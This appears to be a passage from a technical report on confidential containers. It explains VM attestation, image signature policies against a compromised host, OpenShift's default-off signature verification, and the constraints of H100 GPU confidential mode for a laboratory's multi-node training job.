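The checks described so far depend on the node's own software, which an attacker with administrator rights can change. Confidential containers move the pull into a virtual machine that the host can't inspect. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the host stores only encrypted data. A pod starts in these steps:

1. The host starts the virtual machine and tells it which image to run.
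2. The processor produces a signed report on the software that the virtual machine started with.
3. A key service outside the cluster checks this report. If it accepts the report, it sends the virtual machine a signature policy and any secrets it needs.
4. Software inside the virtual machine pulls the image, verifies its signature and starts the container.

The signature policy in step 3 matters because the host supplies the image name in step 1. A compromised host can replace the approved digest with another image's digest, and the virtual machine will pull that image and find that every hash matches. The digest in the pod's description therefore gives no protection against the host unless a policy inside the virtual machine also restricts the image.

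OpenShift sandboxed containers no longer checks signatures by default. An early Red Hat planning ticket proposed building the setting `enable_signature_verification=true` into the virtual machine's disk image. According to Red Hat's *New features and enhancements*, verification was on by default before version 1.11, and pods failed to start if nobody had created a policy. Red Hat turned it off to make the product easier to use and reduce errors. An operator who chose confidential containers to guard against a hostile host should turn verification back on.

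GPUs need their own protection because a training program's data and weights leave the processor's encrypted memory. The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential mode, which encrypts data travelling between the virtual machine and the GPU and produces a signed report that the key service can check alongside the processor's. The host needs an x86 processor with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, so the laboratory's Grace nodes couldn't use this set-up. NVIDIA's Kubernetes software can assign whole GPUs to confidential virtual machines, but only with certain combinations of hardware, drivers and virtual machine software.

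In a large training job, GPUs within a machine exchange data over NVLink, which the H100 doesn't encrypt, although NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs do. Traffic between machines needs separate encryption, which can slow training. Each virtual machine also pulls its own copy of the image, so the 64 nodes can't save time by using images already on their disks. For now, confidential containers are easier to use for an inference service that fits on one machine than for the laboratory's 64-node job.
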